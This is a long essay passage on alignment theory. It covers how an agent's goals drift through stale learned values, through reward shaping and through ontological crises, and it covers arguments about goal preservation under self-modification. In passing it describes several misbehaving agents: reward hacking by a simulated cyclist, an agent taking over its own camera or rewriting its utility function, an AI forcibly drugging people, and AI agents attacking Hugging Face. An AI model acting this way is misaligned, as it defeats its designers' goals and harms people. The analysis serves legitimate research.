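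In a follow-up experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and half of them then tasted sucrose again before the test. The taste reduced the first action but not the second. A stale value attached to the action itself would not easily explain this, because the rats weren't pulling the chain when they tasted the sucrose. More likely, they knew what the action led to but relied on an old estimate of how good sucrose was, so they still wanted it until they tasted it again.

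### A want that appears without a new lesson

Learned values can also be overruled much faster than the update rule allows. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with a lever that slid out of the wall as a sound played. Each time, a tube then delivered water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever predicted sugar, which they liked, and a third predicted nothing.

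After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the animals had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out again, without any salt water. The rats went to it the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the other two levers hardly changed. After the rats recovered from the deficiency several days later, their old dislike of the salt lever partly returned, although they had not tasted the strong salt water again.

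The stored value of that lever should have been strongly negative. A temporal-difference learner would have begun to approach it only after tasting the salt in its new state and finding it good. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates a cue's pull when the animal meets it, using a memory of the sensation that follows and the current state of the body. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) had proposed a formula for this. If we ignore rewards further in the future, the cue's pull is r + log κ, where r is the remembered reward and κ depends on the state of the body. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1, so the pull equals r. If the remembered reward is −1 and κ rises to 20, the pull becomes about +2.

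The rats had acquired a powerful new motivation overnight, but learning had supplied only the connection between lever and salt. The appetite came from a change in the body. An animal with a built-in disposition to seek salt when it runs short has that same disposition throughout. Its want for the lever is new in the same way as the courier robot's want for a tunnel pass.

The result does not extend to everything rats do. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats failed to perform actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. They suspect that a distinctive cue makes the difference. Brain recordings give their view some support. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports that when rats were fed until they were full, their dopamine response to a food cue fell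 quickly, before they had experienced the cue and the unwanted food together again.

*Reward Bases* (2024) describes a way for a brain or a machine to do this that takes little computation. The agent stores a separate value for each type of reward that a cue predicts, and multiplies each value by its current need for that type. In the example above, the token would have a food value of 0.875. When the agent has no use for food, the multiplier falls to 0 and the token no longer attracts it. The agent still relies on stored values and does no planning, but a change in its needs no longer leaves it with an outdated want. The method would not help if the food had been swapped for sawdust, because the agent would need food as much as before.

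### Functional autonomy in people

We can learn only so much from experiments on rats about why a person has loved the sea for forty years. The psychologist Gordon Allport thought such attachments were normal in adults. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but stop depending on them, much as a tree no longer depends on its seed.

Allport describes a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. His other examples include a good workman who cannot bring himself to do a shoddy job, even when it would pay better, and a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. Of a businessman who ruins his health for his plans, Allport writes, "What was once an instrumental technique becomes a master-motive."

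Allport was arguing mainly against theories that traced every adult motive to a few instincts. Freud's followers would explain both the miser and the collector by the sexual drive, while the psychologist William McDougall would explain them by inborn propensities. Allport objected that nobody could agree on which instincts there were, and that uncovering the childhood origin of a phobia seldom cured it. If the phobia still depended on that origin, one might expect the discovery to help more.

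The everyday cases are persuasive but don't rule out the simpler explanation that another reward has replaced the old one. The banker may miss the company and excitement, which he enjoyed from his first voyage. In that case the sea is still a means, but to a different end. Allport also cites experiments in animals. In one, rats that would learn a task only when hungry often kept performing it when full. In another, rats kept taking a long route for a time after learning a shorter one. This behavior resembles the habits of Adams's heavily trained rats and raises the same doubt about whether the animals wanted anything.

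McDougall objected that if practised activities turn into motives, the most practised ones should be the strongest, yet hardly anyone has a passion for getting dressed. Allport replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A toddler dresses for the sake of dressing, and a learner driver is eager to drive, but both lose interest once the skill is automatic. Crafts, science and love remain motives because people never finish mastering them.

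Anyone who makes this reply, right or not, can no longer claim that learning always produces a lasting new motive. People learn thousands of things as a means to something else, and most of them, like tying shoelaces, never come to be wanted for themselves.

### Is the new want terminal?

The token in the worked example looks like a terminal goal by the test of removing the belief. The agent keeps working for tokens after the food has become worthless, and telling it that the food is worthless would not change this.

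But this agent passes the test too easily. Any agent too simple to represent its reasons for wanting things will seem to want them all for their own sake, and this one has only a number attached to the token, with no beliefs about food to remove.

There is also positive evidence that the agent does not want the token for its own sake. The token's value halves with every trial that ends without a reward, and after ten such trials it is below 0.001. If the agent wanted the token for itself, that value should not depend on continuing to get food. The part of the agent that issues rewards has not changed either, and it has only ever rewarded food, not tokens. A better route to reward would displace the token, just as the token displaced whatever came before it.

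However, the value may fade slowly or not at all. With a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the token would take about 69 unrewarded trials to lose half its value. If the designers switch learning off after training, the token will never lose any value. A learned value also stays the same if the agent never tests it again, which is a particular problem with fear. An agent that has learned to expect −1 from a certain corridor will avoid it, and so will never discover that the corridor has become safe. Allport notes that one accident can leave a person with a lifelong phobia.

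So a learned value of this kind is best understood as an instrumental want that the agent has stored and failed to update. In practice, it can last as long as a terminal goal if the agent has stopped learning or avoids evidence that would change it.

The agent would gain a new terminal goal if, instead, its reward system itself changed and, after enough pairings with food, began to give a reward of 0.3 for obtaining a token. The light's value would then settle at 0.3 and stay there, no matter how long the food remained worthless. Something like this may have happened to the carpenter, if her love of her work is what it seems to be. The rat experiments don't show this happening, and the update rule doesn't cause it, because the rule changes V, not r.

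### Extra rewards that leave the goal alone

Engineers often deliberately reward an agent for progress, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may take a very long time to find any reward. But the agent may come to prefer the rewards for progress to the task itself. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving toward a destination and did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles.

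Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way around this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives every situation a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the situation is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives this extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains extra reward for entering a promising situation and loses it on leaving. Over a whole sequence of moves, the potential of each situation along the way is added once and subtracted once, and after discounting the two cancel. If the potential is 0 wherever the task ends, only −Φ of the starting situation remains. The agent's actions cannot change that amount, so whichever way of behaving was best before the extra rewards is still the best.

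The token example shows why the charge matters. Suppose the agent can put a token back and pick it up again, and the designers give it a reward of 0.45 for each pick-up. Taking one token and then eating the food is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.35. Picking the token up and putting it back forever is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.37, so the agent will never eat. Suppose instead that the designers set the token's potential at 0.5 and everything else's at 0. The agent still earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for picking the token up, but it loses 0.5 when it lets the token go, which is also 0.45 after one step's discount. Picking the token up and putting it back now earns nothing in total. Taking the token and then eating is worth 0.9, the same as without the extra reward, so the agent eats.

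Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this potential-based form changes the best behaviour in at least one environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use a cruder bonus safely there.

The theorem also applies to learned values, because they enter the prediction error as γV(s′) − V(s), which is F with V as the potential. This term rewards the agent for reaching the token but subtracts the token's value when the agent leaves. So an agent that treats its current learned values as extra reward has no incentive to collect tokens for their own sake. It can still be wrong about where tokens lead. The theorem concerns optimal behaviour and guarantees nothing about an agent that is still learning or has stopped too early.

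### Whether a limited agent can avoid it

The best argument that learning almost has to create new motivations starts from the fact that every real agent has limited computing power. An agent with unlimited computing power could plan everything from its world model and would never need to store a value.

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "motivation drift" for a real change in what an agent prefers, such as a person learning to like mushrooms. In their account, anything that predicts reward can become rewarding in itself, including an abstract idea. This is how people come to pursue money. It would also explain why a Christian who loses her faith may keep helping the poor and find new reasons to do so. She first helped them to obey God, but over the years helping became rewarding in itself.

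Herd and colleagues think that fixing an agent's goals in advance, and making it work through the whole chain of predictions every time, would stop motivation drift. They object that such planning takes vastly more computation than looking up a stored value, and people seem to plan for only some of their decisions. An agent also has to choose what to think about, and if it had to predict the state of the world before pursuing each line of thought, it might never finish one. They add that fixed goals make another problem worse, since the agent may reinterpret them as its concepts change.

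They suggest a compromise in which the agent uses stored values to choose its thoughts and full planning to choose its actions. This would help, because the agent would reject plans involving tokens once it saw that the food was worthless. Stored values would still have some influence, since a planner can compare only the options that occur to it, and an agent whose attention keeps returning to tokens will consider many plans involving them.

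Another remedy is to refresh the stored values in the background. An agent that hears the food is worthless can imagine going through the sequence repeatedly, applying the update rule to each imagined trial. Ten imagined trials would reduce the values of both the light and the token in the example to less than 0.01. People may do something similar. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, asked participants in a decision task to rate an irrelevant feature they had seen during the task. The ratings rose and fell with rewards, but they also depended on whether the participant's choice had been the right one given how the task worked. The participants' understanding of the task had altered values they didn't need for planning.

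Herd and colleagues' chapter contains no experiments on artificial agents. Its argument supports the claim that if an agent saves effort by storing values, it will sometimes want things it no longer has reason to want. How often this happens depends on how much effort its designers let it put into checking those values.

Other research suggests that a limited agent may do better with extra wants from the start. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto simulated a creature living on a grid, with food and water in different places. They scored it only on how much of its life it spent not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. They tried many reward systems, and the creature scored best with one that rewarded it for not being thirsty as well as for not being hungry.

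With unlimited experience, the creature could have learned the importance of water from the reward for food alone. Its life was too short for that, so a direct liking for water saved it time. This explains well why evolution would give animals an appetite for many things besides offspring. It does not show that learning creates such appetites, because the researchers chose the reward system before the creature's life began and nothing it learned could alter that system. If an agent does better with an extra reward, its designer can still use the potential-based kind where that is enough, but otherwise has to accept an agent whose goal differs a little from the designer's own.

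The AI researcher Pei Wang goes much further in *The self-organization of goals* and argues that in any truly intelligent system, subgoals will inevitably become independent of the goals they came from. The paper describes NARS, a reasoning system built to work with too little knowledge and time. NARS uses its current beliefs to break a goal into subgoals, but does not tie them to the parent goal afterwards. Each subgoal competes for attention in its own right, and it can outlast the parent or even interfere with it. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and writes, "To ban it means to ban intelligence all together."

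Wang gives two reasons. Keeping track of where every goal came from, and checking each time, would use too much of a system's limited resources. It would also often be unwise, because a subgoal may become useful again after its parent has been achieved or dropped. For example, someone who learned to cook to impress a guest would be foolish to forget how after the guest left, since the skill may be useful again.

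The second reason supports only keeping the subgoal in memory, and an agent can remember how to do something without wanting to do it. The first reason concerns the resources needed to keep records, which may be modest. Since the 1970s, AI researchers have built truth-maintenance systems, which record the grounds for each belief and withdraw the belief when its grounds fail. A designer could do the same with goals, perhaps only those with serious consequences, and check them before any major action. Wang rightly says that a system would be hopelessly rigid if it adopted no subgoal until it had proved the subgoal consistent with its original goals. But this is the only alternative Wang considers, and a system could record the grounds for its subgoals without requiring such proof.

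Wang does not conclude that such systems are bound to get out of control. An alienated goal still came from an earlier goal and a belief learned from experience. People who want an AI to develop good goals therefore have to attend to its education as well as its initial goals.

Heylighen (2026) takes the argument further in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* by questioning whether an intelligent agent could have a separate goal at all. Heylighen begins with the frame problem, the old difficulty in AI of working out which of countless possible consequences to consider. In chess, about 30 moves are available at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world has no such limits, so an agent that built a neutral picture of its surroundings and then scored every possible plan against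 its utility function would never act.

Animals avoid this because they don't start from a neutral picture. In Heylighen's account, their values filter for relevance. Pain, fear, curiosity and many learned associations direct an animal's attention to the few things that matter before it deliberates. Language models avoid it by absorbing people's values along with their knowledge, since the text people write contains both. Heylighen infers that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that turning one into an obsessive maker of paperclips would make it less intelligent.

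The first part of this argument is convincing, since any agent in a complicated world needs a learned sense of what is relevant and can't calculate everything. But this sense of relevance need not consist of things the agent wants for their own sake. Chess programs examine only a tiny fraction of the 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. AlphaZero guides its search with values it learned, yet it still gives up its queen to win. Heylighen replies that such shortcuts depend on the particular problem and don't carry over easily to others. That is a reason to expect a general agent to need many more of them, but it doesn't show that any of them must become terminal goals.

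Heylighen also distinguishes the "acquired preferences" of language models from the "inherent values" of living things, which have to keep themselves alive. On this view, training gives a language model preferences but no drive for survival or power. Heylighen expects such a model to choose only intermediate steps that seem sensible and decent by the standards of its training texts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit that prediction poorly, because they too had learned from human writing and still took steps that few of the people who wrote it would have approved of.

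## How a changed picture of the world changes what a goal means

An agent could keep its goal fixed, check every stored value against it, and still end up pursuing something different. Its designers have to state the goal using concepts from the agent's world model, and learning can replace that model.

The usual illustration is an agent built to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification*, an entry on the AI alignment site Arbital, uses diamond because it seems easy to define: carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what they are made of. In the agent's world model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6, and the utility function counts type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. Then the agent discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no objects of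 type 6, so the count is zero whatever the agent does.

A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and would count such nuclei instead. The entry calls this step "utility rebinding" and gives no formula for it, because its writers knew of none.

An agent that can't take this step may behave strangely. One agent described in the entry can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it looks for the simplest atomic universe that would produce them, and settles on one containing an enormous computer, built of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. Its utility function hasn't changed, so keeping a goal word for word does not guarantee that an agent will go on doing what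 its makers wanted.

De Blanc (2011) named this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is an agent's inventory of what exists. According to the Arbital entry, trouble should arise well before an agent discovers new physics, when it merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

A change of context can also disrupt a goal, and Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes this from a change in detail. Pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another, so an agent whose goal is to be polite must revise what counts as polite when it moves abroad, even if its picture of fingers is no more detailed than before. A goal may also turn out to refer to something that doesn't exist, as when a man who has no sister asks an agent to find her.

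Orders in outdated language raise a further difficulty, which Totschnig illustrates with phlogiston. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off this substance, and that a candle in a closed jar went out when the air could absorb no more of it. Suppose one of them had left a machine with orders to keep the laboratory air free of phlogiston. After learning modern chemistry, the machine could read the order as the chemist understood it, in which case there would be nothing to remove. Or it could read the order as the chemist would have understood it had he known modern chemistry, and keep the room supplied with oxygen. Totschnig compares this to the long dispute over how to interpret a political constitution. Both readings are faithful to the chemist, and the machine could not work out which to choose by learning more chemistry.

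### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc proposed a way to translate a utility function automatically from an old model to a new one. Each model has a finite list of states. For each action, a table T gives the chance of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the chance of each observation in each state. The two models have different states, but the agent's possible actions and observations are the same in both.

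The procedure looks for two mappings. One, φ, translates each state of the new model into a state of the old model, or into probabilities over several old states. The other, here called ψ, translates in the opposite direction. A good pair makes the two models behave alike. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, it should get what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the observations should match too.

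De Blanc measures failure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as one becomes a worse guide to the other. With 0 for the old model, 1 for the new one and x for an action, the procedure picks the φ and ψ that minimise this total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Finally, the agent values each new state by using φ to translate it into an old state and looking up that old state's utility. If φ gives several old states, the agent averages their utilities.

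De Blanc describes an agent that believes its corridor is four squares long. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random mappings between the two corridors and improved them in small steps. The table below shows the matches from the best of ten runs. The last column shows how the same mapping would translate a different goal, standing on the third of the four squares.

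| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted to reach the right-hand end still wants to, as most people would expect. The old and new models don't match perfectly in the middle, though. Stepping right from new square 3 certainly leads to square 4, but the route through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and square 5 about 0.5.

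The last column is less reassuring. An agent told to stand on the third square will now prefer the fourth, because it is next to the right end. Its programmers might have meant either "next to the right end" or "third from the left", and the procedure cannot determine which, because it uses only how the states behave.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and intractable for large models. It covers only finite models, and the search found several different mappings that no small change would improve, so an agent's goal could depend on where the search started. De Blanc also left open what to do if the agent acquires new sensors or limbs.

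### Goals about things that turn out not to exist

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI programmed to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it gains a complete scientific understanding of humans and finds that souls do not exist. Tegmark asks what it would do next.

De Blanc's procedure would give this AI a strange answer. Suppose that in the old model a churchgoer's soul is saved with probability 0.9 and anyone else's with probability 0.1, and that souls make no difference to anything the AI can observe. The new model contains churchgoers and other people, but no souls. The two models behave most alike if φ maps each churchgoer in the new model to a churchgoer in the old model who is saved with probability 0.9. Transferring the old utilities through φ then makes each churchgoer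 worth 0.9 and everyone else worth 0.1, so the AI would keep trying to get people into church even though it has concluded that there are no souls.

The size of the mismatch wouldn't reveal the problem either. Souls never affected the AI's observations, so the two models match perfectly and the total mismatch is zero. The procedure finds the nearest substitute for whatever the old goal was about, and it has no way to indicate that the goal no longer refers to anything. Whether filling churches is a mistake depends on why the programmers cared about souls, and neither model contains that information.

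Tegmark thinks that the problem could affect almost any goal we might give an AI, including maximising the meaningfulness of human life. On his view, a strictly well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, but time may have no end. Words such as "good" and "happy" come from our evolutionary history, so there is no guarantee that a superintelligent AI could define them rigorously. According to Tegmark, the only goals we can now program that are sure to stay well defined use physical quantities alone, such as energy or entropy. We have no reason to think that an AI pursuing one of those goals would allow people to survive.

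This sets a very high standard for "well defined". Someone who wants a table doesn't need to know what quarks are, and would want the same table if physicists replaced quarks with something else. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues more generally that everything people value exists only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs, so our values can survive large changes in our knowledge of the lower levels. A footnote adds that it would also be good to know what happens when the high level itself changes. The reply therefore doesn't cover Tegmark's example, because souls were part of the high level.

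Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more exact result about which concepts survive. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent's concept is guaranteed to be found in the other's model, whatever that model looks like, if it meets two conditions. Its value can be worked out from either part alone, and once that value is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.

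Wentworth and Lorell use temperature as an example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can determine the temperature from a sample at either end of the container, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one sample by examining the other. Any other model that explains what the samples have in common must therefore contain the temperature in some form. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, only concepts that meet these conditions are guaranteed to appear in every such model, and that the guarantee holds approximately when the conditions do.

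De Blanc introduced the problem using the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and then learns quantum physics. Under Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, that agent should be able to find its goal again. However, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will look for it, and it applies only where the old and new models agree about the observations. Many things that people care about may not meet the conditions.

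### Caring only about perceptions

Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the utility function over the agent's perceptions. A camera produces bits in the same format whether the agent believes in atoms or quantum fields, so a goal about those bits never needs translating. AIXI, the ideal learner that maximises reward, works this way, so its model of the outside world can change completely without affecting what counts as reward.

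But an agent with such a goal cares only about the bits. If its goal is to see diamonds, it can succeed by building a device that takes over its camera and shows it pictures of diamonds. De Blanc rejects defining goals this way because people who build an agent usually want it to change the world, and a reward signal only stands in for that change. This approach also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, which may not be true of an agent that can upgrade its hardware.

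### Totschnig's argument from meaning

Totschnig uses ontological crises against the claim that a rational agent keeps its final goal. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent understands its goal in terms of its understanding of the world.
2. An agent that learns from experience changes its understanding of the world.
3. So its understanding of the goal may change too, and probably will.
4. Nobody can predict what understanding of the world a very capable learner will reach.
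5. So, for practical purposes, such an agent determines for itself what its goal will be.

This can happen without new physics. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what an AI told to maximise paperclips should count as a paperclip. Staples might count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips so flimsy that they would snap in use. The hardest case is objects exactly like ordinary paperclips in a world where the AI has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more of these objects. The AI has a reason to stop long before that point if a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, but not if shape alone is enough. Totschnig uses this example to show that the meaning of even the simplest goal in the literature depends on how an agent comes to understand the world.

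Petersen wonders whether a precise definition would avoid the question. Programmers could specify objects of a certain alloy, shape and size, each within a stated tolerance, without saying what the objects are for. An AI with that goal might never need to interpret it, and Petersen admits that we would then "still be in serious trouble."

Totschnig replies that technical terms have the same problem. A metre is defined as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so the definition relies on "light", "vacuum" and "second", which rely on further terms and ultimately on scientific theories. If those theories are wrong, the agent will have to reinterpret the definition or give it up. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* traces a similar regress for diamond, from carbon atoms to protons to quarks to whatever quarks may be made of.

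The metre also suggests that such a change may matter little. In the nineteenth century it was the length of a metal bar. In 1960 physicists redefined it by the wavelength of light from krypton, and in 1983 by the speed of light. A carpenter with an order for a two-metre table would have built the same table under all three definitions. Totschnig is right that no definition is safe from every possible discovery, but a definition can change greatly and still apply to the same things. The metre stayed the same length because the people who redefined it made sure that it did. An agent that revises its concepts on its own would need a similar commitment.

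So the third step is well supported if it says "may", but "probably will" holds only if what the agent learns affects the concepts in its goal. A robot that stacks chairs could learn a lot of physics without revising its idea of a chair. The risk is greater for goals such as serving humanity, where even Bostrom and Yudkowsky agree that the agent would have to learn what the goal means.

The conclusion also treats unpredictability as self-determination. A translation may astonish the novelist, but the translator isn't writing his own book, because the original still limits what he can do. Likewise, an agent trying to follow its old goal in a new model is still limited by that goal. Totschnig's phrase "for all practical purposes" concerns whether people could foresee and control what the agent does, and the argument is much stronger on that point than on whether the agent has chosen its own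 goal.

Social concepts may need revising even without new scientific discoveries. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change the world in which their values had a clear meaning. For example, developers might train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Once systems can produce fluent explanations that don't reflect how they reached an answer, an explanation can be clear without being transparent. The paper distinguishes this from an ordinary shift in the data, which retraining could correct. More training in clear explanation wouldn't help, because someone first has to decide whether the value was about explaining clearly or about showing how the system reached its answer.

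### Better understanding or a new goal

Defenders of goal preservation can reply that the goal stays the same in all these cases. The AI still aims to "maximise paperclips", and only its idea of how to do so has improved. Totschnig answers that the words give us no control if we can't tell how the agent will eventually understand them. This is fair, and we also can't tell from the wording alone whether the agent has a new goal, since two people who promise to "be good" may have quite different goals.

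The more substantial reply is that reinterpreting a goal corrects a mistake. Someone who wants carbon and learns that it has six protons knows more about what she wanted, but she doesn't want anything new. In a passage that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom hopes for an AI guided throughout its intellectual growth by "an essentially unchanging final value" that it understands better and better. He grants that the mature AI would probably understand this value quite differently from its programmers, and that how to build such an AI is an open question.

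To tell whether an agent has corrected its understanding of a goal or replaced the goal, we can ask what it would have said before it learned the new fact. Suppose the sailor who vowed to eat no fish still thinks whales are fish, and we ask him whether his vow would cover whales if they turned out to breathe air and suckle their young. If he says no, and later eats whale, he has understood his vow better. If he says the vow covers anything that swims in the sea, and later eats whale because a zoologist has told him it is a mammal, he has replaced the vow.

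The philosopher David Chalmers used a test of this kind for beliefs in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"* (2011). When a rational person learns a fact, she should believe a sentence as strongly as she previously thought she should if that fact were true. If she doesn't, despite reasoning correctly, Chalmers concludes that the sentence has changed its meaning for her. *Quinean Updates* disputes the conclusions Chalmers drew from this about W. V. Quine's philosophy. One can apply the same test to goals without settling that dispute, though a mismatch might also mean that the agent made a mistake.

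The diamond-maker faces a hard case when it learns about carbon-14, a form of carbon with two extra neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, and half of any amount of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The diamond-maker has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Suppose we had asked it, before it knew about neutrons, whether carbon atoms that were heavier than usual and eventually turned into something else would count. It might have had a definite answer, perhaps that anything with the right bonds counts for as long as the bonds last. If so, its later decision to count carbon-14 would come from understanding its goal better.

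But the agent might have had no answer, because its programmers had described carbon as a single kind of thing and had not specified whether bonding or weight mattered more. Two copies of the agent could then decide differently without contradicting anything they had been disposed to say before. Each would keep its old goal and gain a preference that the goal did not contain. To that extent, learning would have created a new terminal motivation, by forcing a decision that the agent had never needed to make.

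*A critique of Chalmers and Jackson's account of concepts* suggests that one way to reduce such gaps is to treat a scientific term's purpose as part of its meaning. If chemists used "carbon" mainly to predict bonding, then carbon-14 counts as carbon. This helps less when a word has several purposes. The Arbital entry compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities that make us care about persons but lack others. Once we think of a mind as made of parts, we have to decide how much each part matters, and we can't settle that from the facts about chimpanzee brains.

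Sometimes we can't apply the test, because the earlier agent could not have understood the question, as an eighteenth-century chemist could not have understood one about neutrons. The test also compares an agent only with its own past, not with what its makers intended. Herd and colleagues mention an AI that begins by making people happy in conventional ways and later decides that it can do better by forcibly giving them heroin. If it would have agreed to this from the beginning, had it known what heroin does, then it has only come to understand its goal better, and the fault was in the goal its makers gave it.

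### The trade-off in how to build a goal

Herd and colleagues use the term "representation drift" for the general process in which an agent's concepts shift as it learns, so that its goals apply to different things. For example, someone who comes to think of cows as pets may start protecting them. Motivation drift, by contrast, changes what the agent prefers.

Hard-coding the goal prevents motivation drift but makes representation drift more dangerous, because everything the agent does depends on one description, and the agent will follow it however its new concepts change what it means. If the designers also forbid the agent to interpret the description for itself, they can't use its intelligence to fill in what they left out. They have to specify something like human happiness completely and by hand, which Herd and colleagues think is probably impossible.

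Letting value spread by association has the opposite effect, because an agent that has come to value many things for themselves won't redirect everything it does when one concept is revised. In Herd and colleagues' account, this is why the Christian who lost her faith could go on helping the poor. The computer scientist Richard Loosemore proposed a related design, in which a very large number of concepts carry some motivational weight and constrain one another. The drawback of letting value spread is that the agent keeps acquiring new wants that nobody chose.

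Herd and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about people and report no experiment that tests it. It is plausible, but the protection depends on wants persisting after their original reason has gone, and that persistence also leaves an agent with outdated values. A believer who keeps her generosity after losing her faith may also keep her old prejudices. The protection would be weak if most of the agent's values relied on the same few concepts, since a single discovery could disrupt them all.

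A designer might try to avoid the choice by telling the agent to check with people whenever it is unsure what its goal means, or by making it uncertain of its goal from the start. Herd and colleagues consider this moderately promising, but the agent still has to interpret "people" and "check". The Arbital entry describes an agent that knows its programmers only as things made of carbon atoms and can't find them once it models the universe as quantum fields.

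Herd and colleagues therefore see a dilemma. An agent might misread a hard-wired goal, with catastrophic results, but motives that spread as human motives do can drift. An agent whose motives spread may also be more inclined to tamper with them deliberately, as people do when they take drugs for pleasure.

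## Whether an agent would choose to change its own goal

Stale learned values and shifting concepts can both change what an agent pursues without the agent deciding anything. But a capable learner may also discover that its goal is stored somewhere it can edit, perhaps as a few lines of code, and that it could choose a different one. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all expect that it would nearly always keep the goal it has.

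### The goal-preservation argument

Their reasoning has five steps:

1. The agent takes whichever action it expects to do most for its present terminal goal.
2. Rewriting the goal is one of the actions open to it, so it judges the rewriting by its present goal too.
3. After the rewriting, it would work for the new goal and not the old one.
4. An agent that works for a different goal will usually do less for the old goal than an agent that still has it.
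5. So the agent will usually expect to do better by its present goal if it keeps that goal, and it won't rewrite it.

Yudkowsky uses the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. In the version given in Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it because he expects that his future self would commit murders, and he doesn't want people murdered. His refusal requires only that he care about the victims, not that he be proud of his pacifism or attached to his own character.

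An AI that wants paperclips would reason the same way about a change that made it want thumbtacks instead. Miller and colleagues explain that it needs a standard for deciding which goal is better, and before the change, that standard is the number of paperclips.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to want to burn them. It would then spend its whole future destroying what it used to love. Because even a subtle mistake could have such lasting effects, Omohundro expects self-improving systems to study themselves closely before editing their own code. He also expects them to state their goals explicitly, so that later versions can't misunderstand them.

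Bostrom thinks that for software agents, keeping the same goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine has little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as some agent with its goal survives.

### Which agents would refuse

Step 1 describes one way of making decisions, and a very capable agent might make them differently. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) state Omohundro's argument mathematically to find out where it fails. In their model, the agent acts on the world at each time step and also chooses its utility function for the next step, which may be the one it already has.

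Let u₁ be the agent's utility function now, u₂ the one it will have at the next step, and so on. Let h₁ be everything that has happened by the end of the present step, h₂ everything by the end of the next, and let γ discount later steps as before. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions, or rules for rating a course of action by its expected results:

- A *hedonistic* agent rates each step by the utility function it will have chosen by then: u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …
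- An *ignorant* agent rates every step by its present function, u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …, but predicts its later actions as if rewriting itself would not affect them.
- A *realistic* agent uses the same sum as the ignorant one, but predicts its later actions from whatever utility function it would have by then.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1.

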